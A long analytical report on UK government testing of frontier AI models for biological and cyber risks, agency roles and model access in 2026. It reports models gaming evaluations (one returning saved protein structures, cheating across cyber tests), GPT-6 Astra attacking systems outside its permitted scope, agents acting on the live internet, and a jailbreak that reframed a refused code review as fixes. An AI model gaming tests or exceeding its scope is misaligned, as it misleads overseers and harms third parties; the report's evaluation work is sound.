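The studies also differ on whether people benefit more from a model when they use it more. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded in growing cells, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. AISI's observation could have another cause, since determined people may both ask more questions and do better work.

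Neither study shows what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models were improving and people were learning to use them better. The participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those given access to models never uploaded an image for advice. But the trial provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

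### Checking written plans in a laboratory

Having someone competent follow a protocol to see whether it works is a step between judging it on paper and testing novices. AISI did this for selected protocols in a "wet lab", a laboratory for physical experiments, to find out whether its marking scheme was reliable. With a reliable scheme, protocols with high marks should work and those with low marks should fail. AISI did not say how many protocols it checked or how it chose them.

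Transformer wrote that AISI had tested the effect on virus protocols in a wet lab. AISI itself claimed only that it had checked selected protocols written by models, and did not say whether these included any that the non-experts had written.

AISI did not name the laboratory. Dstl is a plausible partner because it has laboratories and staff with experience of dangerous substances. UKHSA also has laboratories, some of them at Porton Down. A check on a harmless substitute would need neither organisation, and the trial in Massachusetts shows that a private organisation can run such work on a large scale. AISI's advert for a biological models researcher mentions "external wet-lab collaborations" to test computer results in experiments, but it also names no partners.

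Hong and colleagues were more open about the help they received. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design of their trial, considered the risks of publishing it and authorised publication. Dstl could advise AISI in the same way without carrying out any experiments, but AISI's adverts and trends report don't show whether it does.

### Tests of biological AI tools

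The chemistry and biology team studies chatbots as well as specialised tools that learn from biological data, such as protein structures, and are mainly useful to scientists. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that people who work on biosecurity used to treat these as separate risks. Chatbots could "raise the floor" by giving novices access to dangerous knowledge, and biological tools could "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do things that were previously impossible. The two risks start to merge if a general-purpose model can build or modify a biological tool for someone who lacks the skill.

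On 26 October 2026, AISI published posts about two studies of these tools. The first tested whether coding agents (AI agents that write and run programs) could rebuild a biological tool from a published description. This matters because some developers try to prevent misuse by keeping their code private and choosing who can use the tool.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild a tool from either the full paper about it or only the abstract. Each agent had training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. The researchers then compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one performance measure, where 100% meant the two were equally good. They tested four agents, based on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

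The results depended heavily on the tool. The simplest of the three was a private program for designing molecules, and all four agents matched it, with average scores between 99% and 102%. The second tool, ProteinMPNN, suggests sequences for a protein of a given shape. Given the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% and the other agents between 77% and 92%. An attempt at either tool cost less than $20 on average.

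No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but had saved known structures and returned those instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. The best attempt by Claude Opus 5 scored 60%, and its proteins were much less varied in structure than the original tool's. Twelve hours may also have been too little for anyone, since the tool's own published code scored zero when the researchers trained it for that long.

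These scores overstate what the agents achieved in some ways. An agent that scored more than 100% had concentrated on the one measure the researchers used, and had not necessarily made a better tool. Some agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training, since its code has been public for years. The researchers found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at that tool. Memory is a less likely explanation for the results on the private molecule tool, whose code was never published. The private tool is also the most relevant case for developers who restrict access.

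The second study tested a different safeguard, which was to remove dangerous data before training a model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a protein model with and without data on viruses. Protein models learn patterns in protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Removing the virus data made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged.

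When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing data, the models recovered almost all of their performance on viral proteins. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. That figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, although most of the data is public. This is a problem for developers who rely on filtering alone and release a model for anyone to download, because they cannot control what happens to it afterwards.

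Neither paper lists an author from Dstl or thanks the agency. The first is by researchers at AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The second also has authors from the University of Oxford and the Broad Institute, an American research centre, and the team used a supercomputer run by the University of Bristol. AISI can evidently do and publish this kind of research with civilian partners, though Dstl may have given advice that the papers do not mention.

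Maiwald and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, but they also noted that no established test shows how a better score translates into a greater risk of harm. More computing would not solve this problem. Someone would have to know which predictions would help a person make a dangerous virus and which would only be scientifically interesting. Dstl's biologists are plausible people to ask, and so are the cleared virologists that AISI was hiring.

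## What do GCHQ and the NCSC contribute to cyber testing?

The NCSC helps AISI choose which cyber-attacks to test for, and it helped review the design of AISI's hardest simulated network. Its role in cyber testing is therefore better documented than Dstl's in chemistry and biology. No public source describes staff elsewhere in GCHQ testing a frontier model.

AISI explained its cyber method in its research agenda, dated 6 May 2025 in its list of publications. It starts with attack scenarios and the abilities a model would need to carry them out. It then builds automated tasks to test for those abilities, has experts work with the model directly, and tries to relate the results to real-world risk. At the time, AISI was still planning to test models on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, which have since become its most demanding cyber tests.

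### Choosing which attacks to test for

The AI Security Institute works with the NCSC, LASR and other government cyber experts on scenarios involving harms such as attacks on critical national infrastructure or a large increase in profitable cybercrime.

The NCSC can offer testers judgements like those in its public assessment of AI and the cyber threat up to 2027. In that assessment, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into networks. Testers who accept that judgement have a reason to examine how a model could help a moderately skilled criminal as well as a foreign intelligence service.

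It is unknown whether the NCSC writes scenarios itself or comments on AISI's drafts, and whether it shares unpublished intelligence for the purpose.

AISI then works out which abilities a model would need in each scenario, and how skilled a person would have to be to get that help from it. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, the criminals have to get into the network, take over an administrator's account, find the backups and lock the files. If they can already do most of this with ready-made tools but often fail to reach the backups, a model that helps with the backups adds more danger than one that writes better phishing emails. People who have investigated real attacks would know where attackers usually fail, but AISI does not name the NCSC at this step.

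### Automated tasks and the doubling time

By May 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated evaluations of skills such as finding weaknesses in software, gathering information about a target and developing malware. Many of its cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

AISI grades these challenges at four levels, from tasks for technical people without cyber training to tasks for experts. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

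AISI also uses a "narrow" suite of self-contained tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow about 5.9 times in a year at the newer rate, compared with about 2.8 times at the older one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

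The faster estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But AISI fitted its February estimate to models since late 2024 and did not give the starting date for the November one, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from fitting the curve to a different period.

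The time horizons of the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks in the suite take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Because these models almost always pass the longest tasks, the suite cannot show how much harder a task they could manage. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

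AISI keeps the token limit low, at 2.5 million per task, so that it can compare old models with new ones. The scores therefore underestimate what an attacker with more money could get from a model. Cheating can also make the scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless someone reads the record of the attempt and discounts it.

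AISI does not say that the NCSC wrote these tasks or supplied the human times. In its post on the doubling time, AISI mentions the NCSC only as an organisation that advises businesses.

### Expert probing

Automated tasks are quick to run on an unreleased model, but AISI found that they often don't show the most it can do. A skilled attacker would notice when the model was stuck, suggest another approach and try again. AISI therefore has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model in an open-ended way before and after release. They look for the hardest things it can do and the least human help an AI agent needs to finish a task.

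Expert probing imitates a capable attacker more closely, but its results are harder to compare because two teams may get different performance from the same model. When a team succeeds, it may also be unclear how much the model contributed, since an expert's hint can contain the most difficult idea. Expert time is scarce too, and in 2025 AISI was planning to train its own AI agents to reach the same upper limit without expert probing.

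AISI does not name the experts' employers. People from the NCSC or elsewhere in GCHQ would have relevant skills, as would AISI's own staff and private security consultants. It is unknown whether anyone from the agencies takes part.

### Attacks on a simulated network

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many computers. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began by adapting public challenges, but these were too simple and poorly represented defenders who monitor their networks. AISI then started building its own ranges, with several operating systems and realistic network layouts.

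AISI bought in much of the expertise for its cyber testing. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the American security firm for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. In its published accounts of these early ranges, AISI does not credit the NCSC with any part in their design.

The best known of them is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Models start with access to the network and have to take it over completely. They can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the narrow suite.

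Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed the "Cooling Tower" range in 3 of 10 attempts. This range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial ones.

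### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but too few to measure how often it would succeed. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of sets of ten attempts, and six times or more in about 38%.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10, from about 31% to 83%. These intervals overlap a great deal, so the scores alone do not establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is a further sign of improvement, but it also comes from only a few attempts.

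The results still matter because an attacker may be able to try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and does not affect the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. At 11%, the bottom of the interval, that chance is still about 69%. These figures assume that failure has no consequences, but in a real network a failed attempt could alert the defenders, who could then block the next one.

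AISI pointed out that The Last Ones and the other early range lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered a security alert. The attacker also started with access to the network. From these tests, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

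### A harder network, reviewed by the NCSC

AISI then built a series of harder ranges "in consultation with the NCSC", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

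This is the most specific public evidence that the NCSC contributed to a test of frontier models. A review of the architecture could show whether the simulated defences resembled those of a well-run organisation, a subject the NCSC publishes advice on. NCSC staff could do such a review without operating the models or seeing them before release, and it is unknown whether they did either.

Zero Energy has no attack route deliberately built into it. Its Windows systems are in three separate groups, for corporate work, network management and research. Administrators must use a dedicated computer, and software on the machines automatically blocks suspicious activity. A model starts without login details for these systems. To succeed, it must recover the stored password data of the main administrator in the research group, which would give it control of that group.

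AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault ended another early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% confidence interval |
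|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

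The Zero Energy results are much clearer than the earlier ones, since even the lower bound of each interval is a high success rate. They also surprised AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

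A mistake in the network's configuration made the test easier than AISI had intended. Models could reach internal services from the start, when they should have had to break into the company's outward-facing computers first. The results are therefore evidence of what a model can do once it has access to the internal network. AISI plans to test models both with and without this initial access in the next version.

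The range was also easier to attack than a well-defended real network in other ways. It had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI turned off one of Windows' password protections because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked the latest security updates, and OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

In some ways, a real network is easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no users who might click on a malicious link and none of the forgotten old systems that most large organisations have. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could avoid detection by a capable security team.

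### A test of what a model does without being asked

In September 2026 AISI published results on whether models stay within their instructions. It gave models a simulated security test limited to certain systems and checked whether they attacked others. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

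These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. It thought the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour as a result. The concern extends beyond simulations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that AISI's own agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in a test that July.

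The published account of the GPT-6 Astra test does not mention the NCSC. Knowing how attackers compromise widely used software would help AISI design such a simulation, but it could also have learned this from public reports of past incidents.

### Relating test scores to real risk

To decide how worried to be, a government needs to know how much harm a model could lead to, and test scores alone don't show this. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that testers also have to examine whether attackers would adopt a model and what damage they could do with it. In the researchers' own tests of models as assistants for cyber-attacks, the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, but higher accuracy still does not show who will use them.

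*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) sets out one way to do the calculation. The method divides a scenario into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and the harm each success causes. Researchers first estimate these for attacks made without AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert opinion, and then estimate how AI would change them.

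Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four times a year, 5% of their attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim £2 million. That makes 200 attacks, 10 successes and £20 million of harm a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the harm doubles to £40 million. If the success rate stays at 5% but AI allows 150 more groups to attack just as often, the harm rises to £80 million. A cyber range can help to estimate the success rate, but not how many new groups would start attacking.

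The NCSC's knowledge of attackers would be useful for estimating the other quantities. AISI said in its research agenda that it was creating frameworks to relate its evaluations to real-world risk, but it did not describe them or name a partner for this work, so it is unknown whether the NCSC provides any of these estimates. The NCSC does at least help to interpret the results in public, as Haigh did in his comments on Zero Energy. The NCSC and AISI have also written a joint article for defenders, which AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

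Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the models' abilities, because safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may not yet have learned to use the models well.

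Safeguards may also give only temporary protection, because they are much easier to remove from a model that anyone can download. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on these tasks between January and April 2027.

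The NCSC and AISI also work together on safeguards for models that companies do control. AISI said its research on these safeguards included "close collaboration" with the NCSC. In September 2025 the two published work on whether the methods security researchers use to report software flaws could be adapted for flaws in AI safeguards. Neither fact establishes that NCSC staff try to break the safeguards of particular models.

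### Trials on the government's own code

In 2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, tried frontier models on real public-sector software. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. A model with a high benchmark score may not be good at finding and fixing real weaknesses. In an artificial challenge, the tester usually knows that there is a flaw and what counts as finding it, but real code may have no flaw, or may have one that another part of the system already makes harmless.

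GC3 ran weekly in-person hackathons with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. Teams from nine government organisations used the models to search code that the government had already published. Because the code was public, they could share it with AI companies with very little extra checking.

The organisers gave teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team used a series of AI agents, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions, and a person then checked every result. Another ran ordinary scanning programs, then had models investigate whether an attacker could combine the weaknesses the programs found. A third wrote reusable instructions for Claude based on an earlier audit of hundreds of services.

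The teams reported 407 findings over a month, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let attackers get around a login, see private data or run their own programs on a government system. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The most detailed example concerns a code repository for an important digital service. An old automated process responded to comments on proposed changes to the code. An outsider could make the process run a program of their choice by posting a specially written comment. They might then have been able to steal the credentials it used, approve changes to the code or give themselves a more trusted status. The usual checks on unknown contributors did not apply because they covered proposed changes, not comments.

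The trials are good evidence that models can help people find serious weaknesses in real code, but weaker evidence of how much the models added. Tokens cost about £32 per finding, which excludes the time of the people who built the tools and checked the results. Some of the findings were already known and under control, and the government did not say how many. It also did not describe any comparison with a team using ordinary tools for the same amount of time. However, Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes Paul Chichester of the NCSC as saying that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

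The organisers concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how a team used it. This seems to conflict with Zero Energy, where the two newer models always succeeded and the older one always failed, but the tasks were very different. Searching code can be divided into small jobs with a person checking the results, while the attacker in Zero Energy had to plan and carry out a long operation alone.

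The teams also found that models produced possible weaknesses much faster than people could check them, and that finding a weakness was only the first step in fixing it. A second phase will involve more departments and models, and will include unpublished government code. Sharing that code with an AI company is a more serious decision, because the code may contain weaknesses that outsiders have had no chance to find.

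*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller exercise of the same kind that AISI carried out on its own computers. Both exercises were meant to show how useful the models are to defenders. NCSC and AISI specialists worked together with frontier models in the GC3 trials, but this is not evidence that the NCSC takes part in safety tests before a model's release.

### The rest of GCHQ

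In an interview reported in *Securing the age of AI*, published by BCS, the professional body for computing, GCHQ said that government responsibility for AI safety testing "largely sits with" AISI. It said the NCSC works closely with AISI where their roles overlap, especially on models with cyber abilities and on how well the models' safeguards hold up. GCHQ did not describe any other part of the agency as involved in testing.

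In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers described a similar division of labour, in which AISI assesses frontier models and the NCSC defends the UK online and publishes guidance.

The word "largely" allows for the possibility that someone else does some of the testing. GCHQ's intelligence staff know how to break into computer systems, which would be useful for designing a cyber range or probing a model. They could help directly, or their knowledge could reach AISI through the NCSC with no public sign of its source. No official has said that either happens, but GCHQ would have reasons to keep such work secret, so the lack of a public account is not evidence that it does none.

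## How do unreleased models reach British government testers, and can access be withdrawn?

AI companies give AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, so either a company or its home government can stop the supply. Both possibilities became real in 2026. That September, AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

### What the companies have agreed to

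In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised the UK "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The promise had no legal force. AISI was still receiving models under voluntary agreements in October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

The government has since published a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. Anthropic signed in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda record what the parties intend to do, but are not legally binding. They are mostly about using AI in public services, science and the economy. They support work with AISI in general terms, but don't specify when a company will hand over a model or which versions AISI will get.

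The AI Security Institute has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The company said it would share its models, data and ideas for joint projects, such as research on monitoring how a model reasons. Such research can use models already on sale, so the memorandum does not commit the company to submitting every new model for testing.

If more detailed testing contracts exist, the companies and the government have kept them private. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a company must give notice before it ends access, or whether AISI may show a model's answers to another agency.

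Ministers have described AISI's access as almost unmatched. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Narayan called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said that only the US shared it, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In another answer recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister claimed that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. "Engaged with" could mean a meeting, so this is weaker evidence of testing than the statement about Mythos and Fable.

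Companies have reasons to take part even without a legal duty. AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a company would rather learn of a weakness from AISI than from an attack. The company can also tell customers that a government has tested its product.

### How a company gives access

Outsiders can test a model without receiving its weights, the billions of numbers that the company sets during training. The company runs a copy on its own computers, and the testers send it prompts and receive the answers. This is the usual arrangement for outside tests of models that the public cannot download. It makes theft of the weights less likely and lets the company end the test at any time by closing the testers' account.

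OpenAI and Anthropic each described AISI's access in posts from September 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had given AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance on biological risks and a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer requests that the released version would refuse. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. Anthropic wrote that it had provided versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with details of known weaknesses. AISI could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests and answers) gave to each attempt.

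Each kind of access is useful for a different question:

| What the company provides | What testers can find out | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of the model | Which dangerous abilities to expect, while the company can still act | The company may improve the model before release |
| A version with safeguards reduced or off | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Little evidence of what an ordinary user could get from it |
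| The planned release version | How hard its safeguards are to bypass | The company may change the safeguards after the test |
| Private information about the safeguards | Where the defences are likely to be weak | Most attackers would not have this information |

The first limitation mattered for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the blogger thezvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI originally tested an early version, and its later report showed a substantial gap between that version's abilities and the final one's. There are too few cyber-range scores to establish the gap by themselves, but a government that relied only on the first test could have underestimated the model Anthropic later provided to others.

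Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 after late changes to its safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little harsh, because the outside testers had also checked it, but they were working for OpenAI.

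AISI's cyber results from December 2026 came from models without their usual safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI regarded the results as a minimum estimate of what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could do. The public could not have run the same test on the ordinary versions, which would probably have refused the tasks.

### How long testers get

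Testing has no standard length. AISI and its American counterpart warned in 2024 that they had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited time, and that a longer test could have found more. METR had access to an early Claude Mythos Preview for "a limited window" in March 2026. Work on safeguards can last longer. OpenAI wrote that AISI had begun testing its protections against biological misuse in May 2025, about three months before it released GPT-5.

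The time needed to study people can limit testing more than computer time does. At its fastest, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in just over five hours, so even a short testing period allows several attempts. The Massachusetts trial of novices lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. If a company gives AISI a model three weeks before release, AISI cannot complete a similar study in that time.

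AISI therefore has to prepare most of its tests before it gets the model, as it did with Zero Energy. Dstl and the NCSC could also give much of their help at this stage, because experts can decide which threats matter and what a dangerous answer would look like without access to the new model.

### Do Dstl and GCHQ staff use the models?

None of the published official statements described so far shows that Dstl or GCHQ staff have used an unreleased model through AISI, or that AISI's agreements forbid it.

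The answer also depends on what counts as access. Suppose AISI is testing whether an unreleased model can help someone make a nerve agent. A Dstl chemist could write the questions and never see an answer. They could mark the answers afterwards, which would show them what the model can do without letting them control it. They could sit beside an AISI tester and suggest the next question. Or they could have their own account and test the model alone. A company might accept the first arrangement but object to the last.

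Officials have mostly talked about expertise. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister repeated the partnership plans announced when AISI was renamed. The Star reported that AISI works with the national security agencies to identify and prepare for new threats. Neither account mentions the agencies using the models themselves.

There are signs that Dstl and the NCSC have closer contact with frontier models. The manager of AISI's "technical interface" with Dstl was to handle data sharing, which could include sharing models' answers. GCHQ said the NCSC works closely with AISI on how well safeguards hold up, which would be hard to do without seeing some results. NCSC specialists also worked with frontier models in the trials on government code, but these were not pre-release tests.

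A secondment would blur the distinction between AISI's access to a model and Dstl's. A Dstl scientist seconded to AISI could use a company's model as a member of AISI's staff and then return to Porton Down, although the company had dealt only with AISI.

Companies may care which part of the state uses a model. GCHQ can lawfully break into computer systems to gather intelligence, and a model without cyber safeguards could help with that work. If OpenAI or Anthropic provides such a model for a safety test, it may want assurance that nobody will use it for anything else. An agreement could give that assurance by limiting access to AISI's own staff, but it could also allow access for named people from other agencies. If GCHQ obtained a model directly from a company, AISI's agreement would not apply.

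The simplest explanation of the public evidence is that the agencies usually help design and interpret tests while AISI's staff operate the models. This is an inference, and it is weaker for the NCSC than for Dstl because the NCSC also works on safeguards.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

At the beginning of June 2026, several months before the dispute over British testing, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, companies would voluntarily let the US government preview certain models before any other "trusted partner" sees them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The threshold that decides which models qualify is classified.

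Ten days later, on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used compulsory powers to bar Anthropic from providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as cyber and biology, three days earlier. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* reported that a leaked version of Lutnick's notice covered every entity outside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic cut off all users in response, including Americans, perhaps because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

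The cause was a disagreement over a jailbreak. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* cites Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to assess the jailbreak research. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes through a manual process with several steps. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not block such requests without making the models worse at repairing software.

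She and other security specialists signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls. The 42 signatories argued that other models had comparable abilities and that the ban deprived defenders of the best tools. The first argument is a good reason to doubt that the ban did much to stop attackers. The second is less conclusive, because a tool that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers. Many signatories worked for companies that use such tools, though this doesn't make them wrong about how the tools work.

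According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the US lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access. The deal therefore strengthened the US government's position as the first tester.

AISI had tested both models before their release. As an organisation outside the US, it would have lost access on 12 June if the leaked text was accurate and contained no exception for allied governments. Any access Dstl and GCHQ had through their own arrangements with Anthropic would have ended too. Public accounts of the ban do not show whether Britain received an exception.

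In August, American legislators were still asking the administration what process and standards it used to decide when a model was dangerous enough to restrict, including for foreign nationals (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Published standards would also have helped AISI predict which models it was likely to lose access to.

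### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. Partners got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that Anthropic set up after launching the first Mythos model. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

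AISI was not among the organisations with access. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI but had given it to similar American bodies. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

Henry de Zoete confirmed in a September letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express's account of the letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. AISI had therefore lost access because of its location, and there is no sign that Anthropic had a particular complaint about it.

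The committee was already unhappy with AISI over a delayed meeting. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete that the committee had been waiting almost two months for the meeting, and that AISI had finally proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a response by 15 September but did not mention Mythos, so his letter is evidence of poor relations between AISI and the committee, not of a protest about access.

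It is less clear who made the decision, because Anthropic has not explained it publicly. Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government, which suggests that the government had some influence. But Anthropic may also have chosen a cautious launch to avoid a repeat of June, when it had to switch off its best models worldwide. Both explanations could be true, since that experience might have led Anthropic to ask for permission before sharing its next model.

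The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work with the company, and pointed to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra the week before. That test was evidence that AISI had not lost all its access, but it could not show what Mythos 5.1, a different company's model, would do.

### The White House request

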